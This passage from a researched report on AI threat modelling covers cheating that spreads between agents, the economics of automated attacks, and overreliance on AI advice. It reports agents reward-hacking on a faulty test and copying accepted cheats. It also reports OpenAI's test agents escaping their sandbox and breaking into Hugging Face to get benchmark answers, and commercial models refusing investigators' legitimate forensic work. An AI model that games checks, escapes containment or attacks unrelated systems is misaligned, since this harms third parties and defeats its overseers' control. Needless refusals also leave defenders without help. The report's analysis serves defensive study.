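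AI reviewers were unreliable as a defence. SICA's committee of three reviewers approved the insecure instructions. The researchers added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems. It first accepted the change as necessary for the tests, and half of the agent's answers were then insecure. In the next round it objected, and all the answers were secure. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a binding veto, adding trusted security exercises to any outside benchmark, and having people supervise the process.

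They also recommend ordinary security analysis of the exercises and the changed agent. This should work well against their own attack, because the insecure instructions are stored as readable text in the agent's files. In that respect, the agent is easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler, whose source code contained no trace of the backdoor.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model, instructions and code stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna,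 with the model version and settings fixed.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the rejected code in the record, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

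Vaid offers two explanations, and the results support both. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was marked as "accepted" in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label.

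Clearing the context removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Cheating was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in real deployments. But cheating can also start without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one agent found a way to fool the program that checked mathematical proofs. A shared library automatically saved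 every accepted proof, and other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

A security team that compared version numbers before and after such an outbreak would find no difference, because only the contents of a shared file would have changed.

### Pinning, change control and rollback

Administrators have managed changing systems for decades. Vendors ship updates, and servers drift from their documented settings as staff make small repairs. Administrators usually handle these changes with version pinning (staying on one tested release until the team chooses to move), change control (reviewing and recording each change before it takes effect) and rollback (restoring an earlier state).

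All three work for agents, up to a point. A company can pin the model, as Vaid did, and keep the agent's instructions and tools in the same repository as its other code, where the agent can read but not edit them. It can also log where every memory came from and save a copy of the whole memory each night, so that the memory has numbered versions too. Companies can largely choose not to let an agent modify itself, which is a strong argument for the agencies that want to keep AI security within existing frameworks.

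But a company can pin a model only as long as the provider offers it. The original DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since deprecated. Change control depends on a reviewer who can recognise a bad change, and the edits that Das and colleagues studied mostly looked like improvements. An agent may also save more memories in a day than anyone will read.

Rollback requires knowing when the compromise began. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because every action is logged under the agent's own identity and looks legitimate. By then, deleting one false memory may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that when an agent acts on a false memory, it can create new copies of that memory by recording what it did. Restoring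 the whole memory from before the compromise removes every copy, but it also erases everything useful the agent has learned since, and it doesn't recover money already paid out.

### When to redo the analysis

The procurement agent's owners could sort changes like this:

| Change | Is there a version number? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the pinned model | Yes | Redo the analysis and repeat the attack tests |
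| An administrator adds a tool or raises a spending limit | Yes, under change control | Redo the analysis |
| The agent edits its instructions or writes a tool | Only if the company tracks those files | Review the change before it takes effect |
| The agent remembers that a supplier closes on Fridays | Only if the company saves copies of the memory | None |
| The agent remembers that a supplier has a new bank account, or needs no approval | Only if the company saves copies of the memory | Block it until someone confirms it |
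| Another agent begins to rely on its output | No | Add the data flow and redo the analysis |
| Agents copy a shortcut from a shared record | No | Detect it by testing behaviour |

A change that calls for a new analysis may also mean that an existing security certificate no longer applies. Analysts assume that the system will stay as they found it. A careful company can ensure that this holds fairly well for the model, instructions and tools, but it holds for memory only if someone screens the entries that matter.

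The last change in the table triggers no alert, so the company has to look for it. It could regularly run a fixed set of test tasks on a copy of the agent that includes the agent's current memory and shared records, because a fresh copy would probably pass even if the agent in use had changed. The refund agent went wrong within ten conversations, so it may be better to schedule these tests by the amount of work done than by the calendar. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise checking permissions every time an agent acts, not only when it starts up. This prevents an old approval from authorising whatever the agent has since learned to do, though it doesn't stop the agent from changing.

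## How does automation change the attacker that defenders plan for?

A threat model can go out of date even if the system never changes, because attacks on it can become cheaper. The procurement agent's owners may have decided years ago that nobody would spend weeks breaking into their old supplier website, because a skilled person's time cost too much.

### How analysts rank attackers

Analysts usually sort attackers by skill, money, time and access, then decide which ones the system has to withstand. In his article on attack trees, Schneier adds willingness to take risks. Organised criminals may risk jail, for example, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery.

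The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, assigns points to an attack based on the resources it requires. An attack that takes several experts two months scores 8 for expertise and 7 for time. If it needs no inside knowledge, special access or special equipment, the total is 15, which counts as "moderate". An evaluator who only has to test a product against weaker attackers can ignore it. If software let one untrained person carry out the same attack in a day, it would score 0, and every evaluator would have to consider it.

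An invented example shows the effect in money. Suppose that breaking into a small company's invoicing system takes an expert 80 hours at $100 an hour, and that the attacker can steal $5,000:

profit = $5,000 − (80 × $100) = −$3,000

Suppose an attack would bring in $5,000 but cost more than that in human labor. An attacker motivated by money would not attempt it, so the analyst leaves it out of the threat model. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the attacker makes a profit of $4,800, and the analyst no longer has that reason to leave the attack out.

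The agent doesn't even need to be reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth making whenever

p × $5,000 > $200, or p > 4%

An expert attack would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, because it costs $8,000 and would bring in only $5,000. For the same $8,000, the attacker could use the agent to attack 40 similar companies. If a tenth of those attempts succeeded, they would bring in $20,000.

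Cheaper attacks also change which safeguards are worth having. Suppose the company moves its login page to an obscure address, which doubles the work an attack takes. That costs the expert another $8,000 but the agent's operator only another $200. Deleting an unused administrator account removes a route of attack completely, so it works equally well against both.

Automation makes some steps in an attack much cheaper but doesn't change the cost of others. It doesn't lower the price of a $20,000 bribe, for example, and criminals still have to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. The cheapest attack in an attack tree may therefore no longer be the one the analyst found last time.

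### Have real attacks become cheaper?

Attackers don't publish their costs, so the evidence is indirect. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published few of the technical details that outsiders would need to test its estimate.

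For most of 2026, officials expected a wave of automated attacks that they had not yet seen. By September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Little had changed by 3 November, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the annual report of the UK's NCSC.

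Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, gives no figure for the rise but reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. Developers originally built them to help companies test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

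Counts of software flaws are more precise but harder to interpret. Researchers and companies record each publicly known flaw under a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A different count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026.

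Even with that constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the total doubles. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October that Google had found almost 100% growth in exploitation. The share is also a doubtful measure. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both counts, does not calculate it because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws without affecting the number exploited.

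Attackers have become faster as well. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Easier attacks would produce such a drop, though it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. But in July, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that AI was helping people more with discovering flaws than with exploiting them.

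### 17,600 actions in four and a half days

The most detailed record of an automated intrusion is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July 2026 and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. A person who took a minute for each action would have needed more than seven 40-hour weeks.

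The agents started in a test environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that provided the environment with software packages. They then took over an unprotected application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. From there they supplied Hugging Face with malicious datasets, which made its servers reveal passwords and run the agents' code. With the passwords, they moved into several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

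*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder would have reason to give up after thousands of failures. Hugging Face concludes that agents let an attacker test far more paths and replace failed ones much faster.

The record is good evidence of persistence, but it does little to show that the cost was low. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) argues that such tools make a long, patient campaign cheaper. But the agents' operator reported that they used substantial computing power just to reach the internet, and did not say what this cost.

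### Was it misuse?

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. It guessed that someone had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used an open-weight one, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had weakened their tendency to refuse such work and had not applied the filters it uses on its public products. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

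Automated misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harmful work at a speed or scale that people could not manage. On the published evidence, the Hugging Face incident was not misuse, because OpenAI asked its models to attack test targets but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The case is closer to the Anthropic tests in which models attacked real companies. OpenAI may still be responsible for failing to contain its agents.

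Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris, a graduate student, was convicted under the same law although he called the worm an experiment. One difference is that he released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

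The agents' motive is as hard for an analyst to plan for as their persistence. The calculation with the invoicing system compares the cost of an attack with what a thief could gain. Test answers are worth nothing to a thief, so Hugging Face had no reason to expect a long campaign to steal them. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had a correct answer but had read online that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

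NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals much. That seems right for criminals and spies, but the prediction doesn't cover an AI agent that has no hostile operator and attacks an unrelated party as a shortcut to completing its task.

### When the attacker is a paying customer

For a company that sells AI, the attacker may also be a customer with a valid account who uses the product as designed, and the victims may be people the company has never dealt with. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and divided the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

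Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already entered, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the figures don't show how common misuse is or what more careful users do.

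An analyst who applied STRIDE to the provider's own diagram could easily miss all this, because the victim doesn't appear on it. The customer is using their own account, nobody has altered or stolen the provider's data, and the service is running normally.

Abuse cases can fill this gap. Software designers often describe what a product is for in use cases, short accounts of who wants something from it and the steps they take to get it. In 1999, the computer scientists John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed describing harmful interactions in the same way, including those that harm someone other than the system's owner. The company that sells the procurement agent might write this pair:

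| | Use case | Abuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A customer with a valid account | A customer with a valid account |
| Goal | Buy supplies at a good price | Collect money on false invoices |
| Steps | The agent emails suppliers, negotiates and arranges payment | The agent emails strangers, argues that they owe money and sends bank details |
| Who could lose | Mostly the customer | Companies that have never heard of the provider |
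| What the provider could notice | Repeated business with the same suppliers | Thousands of new recipients, and complaints |
| What the provider could do | Nothing | Limit new recipients, check the customer's identity, close the account |

You can't tell the two columns apart from a single email, because honest companies also chase unpaid invoices. The provider has to look for patterns in each account's activity over time instead of judging each request separately.

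Providers can't refuse everything that looks suspicious without also blocking defenders. While investigating the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff sent the recorded attack commands to commercial models, which refused much of the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

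When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose, as another invented example, that a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers, and that its filter catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and 9,999 honest customers. Only about one flagged customer in 100 is an attacker, so closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

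Identity checks help because they give the provider information that isn't in the request. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, and it added Hugging Face after the intrusion. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no account that a provider could close. The NCSC's November warning mentions both cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones. Writing abuse cases is therefore worthwhile for providers, but the companies being attacked can't rely on them.

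### Would good practice have been enough?

The NCSC says that in the attacks it has seen, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools give attackers no ability that they could not have had before. It adds that good security practice can prevent nearly all of them. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected much the same, with more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

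This reply is strong because it comes from an agency that handles real incidents and has repeatedly warned about AI. If attackers come in through forgotten keys and unpatched servers, companies need to remove the keys and patch the servers, and a new theory of threat modelling is no substitute. OpenAI reached a similar view after its own incident. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

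The Hugging Face intrusion only partly supports the reply. The agents used some passwords that people had left exposed on the internet, which is an old mistake. They also found previously unknown flaws, which no company could have patched in advance. Stricter isolation might still have kept them from moving from one data-processing server to several internal systems.

The NCSC's observations are limited too, because the attacks that victims notice and report are the noisy ones. The agency warns that future tools may be quieter, and the models are improving quickly. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring remarks about novelty, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built, even though the network's designers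 had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC now advises companies to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

Defenders can automate too. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and analysed the log in hours instead of days. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because companies can't yet trust an AI to defend their systems on its own. Attackers lose little when their agent fails, even thousands of times, but a single mistake by a defender's agent, such as wrongly shutting down payroll, can disrupt the company as an attack would.

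### New inputs, and a weaker filter

The NCSC's reply also criticises how companies have used threat models. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, says the danger comes from vulnerabilities that organisations "tolerated for far too long". Some of that was neglect, but a company could also have tolerated a flaw because a competent analyst advised that nobody would spend 80 hours on it. In that case, the old threat model would have justified leaving a flaw that good practice required the company to fix.

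Most of the repair consists of putting new numbers into the old method. Analysts can replace the price of an expert's time with the price of an agent's, allow for thousands of attempts, and reopen every risk they once accepted because an attack seemed too laborious. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has already done something like this for flaws in federal systems. In a directive of 10 June 2026, described by Cornelißen, it tells agencies to ask four questions about each flaw:

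- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Has anyone already exploited the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

None of the four questions covers the cost of the attack, for good reason. In the invented example, the agent does the expert's work at one-fortieth of the price. If the same discount applied everywhere, stealing $5,000 would be profitable even if it took expert labour that used to cost nearly $200,000. Almost every technical route on an analyst's list would then be worth an attacker's while. The cost calculation would still be correct, but the analyst could no longer use it to decide which routes to ignore. A company whose own staff still cost $100 an hour would have to choose what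 to fix first by how exposed each system is and how much damage an intruder could do.

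## Can loss of trust be treated as a security harm?

A company that ranks its systems by how much damage an intruder could do must first decide what counts as damage. Traditional analysts look for stolen or altered data and services that stop working. But suppose the procurement agent invents a price increase and the finance department pays it without checking. The company has lost money because someone believed a false statement, even though the contract in the repository still has the right price, nobody has read anything they shouldn't, and every system is running.

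### Overreliance, underreliance and trust erosion

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. For example, after one bad experience, the finance department might dismiss a correct warning about a duplicate invoice. Trust erosion is a decline in justified reliance on a system, a source or an institution, caused by AI errors or deception. If the agent sends suppliers enough false messages, for instance, they may stop believing genuine ones from the company's staff.

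Loss of trust is a harm when the trust was justified, meaning that people stop relying on an agent that deserves it. When people stop using an agent because it gives bad answers, their trust has fallen for a good reason. A company that simply tried to keep trust high would also be protecting unjustified trust.

### Does integrity already cover false content?

A defender of the triad can object that a false answer is just a failure of integrity, but that depends on how integrity is defined. US federal law defines it as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes authenticity. This definition fits the Air Canada case badly, because nobody modified the airline's policy page and the answer did come from the airline's chatbot.

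An older and broader idea of integrity fits better. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error. Their model requires a company's records to match the real world. If the stock list shows 100 boxes, the warehouse should contain 100, and someone should count them periodically. By this standard, a false refund policy is an integrity failure even if no attacker caused it. An analyst could treat each of the procurement agent's statements about a contract as a record, and require software or a person to check it against the contract.

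Even this broad version covers only the content. If the finance department dismisses a correct warning, the mistake lies in how people responded. An assistant can also mislead a buyer using only true statements, by leaving out a competitor's lower price. The objection therefore deals with much of overreliance, but not with underreliance or a wider loss of confidence.

### How well do people judge AI advice?

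*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group had averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

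When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so being wrong did not make the model less persuasive. People tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate comparison, they trusted the model more than a human adviser (83% against 65%).

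The questions were difficult, so participants had good reason to take advice, and all 123 people in the first experiment were students. The result about feedback is still worrying because many AI users get no feedback. Moffatt learned that the chatbot was wrong only after paying for his ticket, and a finance department might never learn that a price increase was invented.

People can trust an AI too much and too little in the same task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%. Since only a quarter of the advice was wrong, this means they accepted about 61% of the wrong advice they received. A richer interface led them to follow the AI more often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. They accepted 67.8% of correct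 advice and 56.2% of wrong advice in one version, and 77.4% and 64.6% in the richer one.

Explanations can make overreliance worse. In the tutoring decisions studied in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people followed the AI's mistakes more often when it gave its reasoning in writing, and the effect was medium-sized. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

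### Open and covert persuasion

An operator can also instruct an AI system to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

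AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The correlation between the share of false claims and their sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05. A company therefore can't count on users to catch a persuasive assistant's errors. Five to ten months later, however, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

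People in those studies had agreed to have a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally.

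This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In a vote on the policy, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage this. But the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark also seems much weaker than a sustained argument.

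These findings weaken the case that a provider could quietly swing an election by changing a chatbot's instructions. They are less reassuring about a procurement assistant that secretly favours one supplier, because it would discuss suppliers all day, whereas basic income rarely comes up in conversation. Neither study tested such an assistant. An analyst who used only the triad might overlook this risk, because a provider is entitled to change its own product's instructions and breaks no access rule by doing so.

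### AI-written reports and the curl project

Security teams have also had trouble knowing which vulnerability reports to trust. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of genuine security flaws, and it eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, partly because people were submitting flaws that an AI had made up.

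On 26 January, the project's founder announced the end of the payments in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations, to GitHub. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this was a mistake, partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

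On 22 April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were again confirmed as vulnerabilities, although almost all now involved AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the maintainers had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. They refused all security reports in July so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others can help.

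The loss of trust was a separate problem from the loss of maintainers' time, which an analyst could call denial of service. The workload kept growing in 2026 even as the reports became more reliable. The two problems also called for different responses, since ending payments was meant to discourage invented reports, while handling the many good reports that came later required more people.

Some critics of AI have told Stenberg to ignore all AI-written reports. He refuses because many describe real flaws, and ignoring those would leave users exposed. That would be underreliance on AI, caused partly by other people's overreliance, since some who sent false reports presumably believed their AI.

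The curl case is weak evidence about institutions in general. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Node, in the year before curl stopped paying. Stenberg suspects the money attracted bad reports, but he can't explain why curl suffered more than the others.

### Adding trust and autonomy to the triad

In 1998 the security consultant Donn Parker proposed adding possession, authenticity and utility to the triad. A thief who steals an encrypted disk and can't read it has taken possession without breaching confidentiality. An owner who loses the key still has the data but can't use it, which is a loss of utility. Authenticity concerns whether information is genuine and valid, so it comes closest to covering a chatbot's false answer. But all six of Parker's elements are properties of information, and none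 concerns whether people are right to believe it.

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy, which do concern belief, to the security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability (CIA). Aydin defines trust as "justified confidence in AI-generated knowledge claims when facing adversarial manipulation". Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they make decisions with AI. Aydin recommends protecting trust by tracing claims to their sources, reporting uncertainty accurately and checking claims against independent sources, and protecting autonomy with pauses and confirmation steps that give people time to think.

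Taken literally, the definition of trust excludes the Air Canada case, because nobody was manipulating the chatbot. Aydin also broadens integrity to include accurate reasoning under attack, so an analyst could classify the same false answer as a failure of either trust or integrity.

The scoring applies to seven weaknesses of AI models. For each one, Aydin calculates

raw risk = E × I × κ

where E is the share of attacks that succeed, I is the impact, and κ reflects how much the result varies between models. He rescales the seven results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. He then multiplies each by (1 − η), where η is the share of successful attacks that a safeguard prevents. A negative η means that the safeguard made things worse. These are four of the seven:

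| Weakness | Attacks that succeed | Risk before safeguard | η | Risk after safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing sources | 93% | 9.3 | 0.00 | 9.3 |
| Accepting planted errors | 56% | 5.2 | −0.32 | 6.9 |
| Losing important content among irrelevant material | 93% | 10.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Taking on a role that overrides its limits | 22% | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

The rescaling is a serious flaw. Attackers could make a model take on an improper role 22% of the time, yet this weakness scores zero before any safeguard because its attack rate is the lowest of the seven. If every attack rate halved, the scores before safeguards would stay the same. Aydin also sets the impact to 1 throughout, so an invented footnote counts as much as an invented drug dose.

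The evidence comes from 12,180 trials on seven models and a study of 151 people. The most useful finding is that telling models to verify information never reduced their acceptance of planted errors and in the worst case increased the error rate by 135%. A team should therefore test each safeguard on the model it uses. In the human study, a three-minute lesson improved people's security decisions by 7.9 percentage points. But neither study measured trust or autonomy separately. For example, the model trials recorded whether a cited source existed, not whether anyone believed the citation.

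### Who should be responsible?

Microsoft wants threat modellers to list users' trust as an asset because teams often under-protect abstract things such as trust and correctness. Its security team also claims, without offering evidence, that failures in these areas do the most lasting damage. Neglect is a plausible concern, since analysts are unlikely to ask about something that isn't on their diagram. Microsoft also attributes overreliance to designs that make errors hard to spot, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

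The case against making security teams responsible for public trust is that they can revoke a password or block a payment, but they can't restore confidence in airlines or journalism. A team that has to deal with every social harm will also have less time to patch the servers that attackers exploit. It can't tell whether it is protecting trust without a way to measure trust, and a poor measure could do damage. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a team with a target for users' trust ratings might meet it by making the assistant flatter people.

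Both sides have a point, but a company can list a harm without making the security team responsible for it. Microsoft describes AI threat modelling as a responsibility that engineering, product and design teams share. For the procurement agent, the security team could use software to compare each price with the contract. The product team could make the agent show the clause it relied on, and the finance department could decide which payments a person must check. None of these teams can protect the public's confidence in business email, although they can stop their own agent from sending false messages.

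### Measuring reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system, but their answers may not match what they will do. In Velez and colleagues' study, covert persuasion did not noticeably change how much people said they trusted the chatbot, but it made them slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.113 standard deviations in each case.

Other measures look at what people do with the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it:

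weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a buyer expects a part to cost $900, the agent suggests $1,300 and the buyer settles on $1,200, the buyer has moved $300 of the $400 toward the suggestion, so the weight is 0.75. Researchers also record whether people choose the model's answer instead of looking up the answer themselves, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier studies. A company could measure this from its own logs by counting how often staff open the contract before they approve a payment.

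None of these measures shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have. For that, the company has to know which outputs were wrong, and it can plant some errors to find out, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Suppose it shows staff 100 of the agent's statements about contracts, after changing 20 of them to be false. Staff accept 64 of the 80 true statements and 12 of the 20 false ones:

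- overreliance = 12/20 = 60%
- underreliance = 16/80 = 20%
- difference in acceptance = 64/80 − 12/20 = 20 percentage points

The difference measures how well staff can tell true statements from false ones. A general warning that the agent makes mistakes might reduce overreliance only by making staff suspicious of everything, which would leave the difference about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the difference was 11.6 points with one interface and 12.8 with the other.

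The company also needs a comparison group that works without the agent. *AI Knows Best?* counts a person as over-reliant whenever both the person and the AI are wrong, but some people would have made the same mistake alone.

With these figures, a company could set a launch condition, such as requiring staff to catch 90% of planted errors in payments above $5,000. It has no such test for trust in a whole profession or institution. One might be modeled on Curl's confirmation rate, using a public record, kept for years, of how often a source turns out to be right. If confidence in the source fell, anyone could then check whether the source had become less reliable or people had become too suspicious of it.

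## How have threat-modelling methods been extended, and do the new ones find more?

Before a company can measure how often its staff accept false statements about contracts, someone has to think of that failure. Threat-modelling methods help people think of failures, and researchers have proposed many new methods for AI since 2024. Most extend or rewrite STRIDE's list of six threats. A smaller group borrows hazard analysis from safety engineering. Hazard analysts start from unacceptable losses and work back to the actions that could cause them, with or without an attacker.

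The new methods lead analysts to ask questions they might not ask with an old checklist. There is much less evidence that these methods find more real failures than a competent team would with plain STRIDE.

### The model as a possible attacker

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group, proposed an early method called Models-As-Threat-Actors, which needs no new list of threats. It advises designers to treat a language model as a potential attacker and to deny it anything they would not give an attacker.

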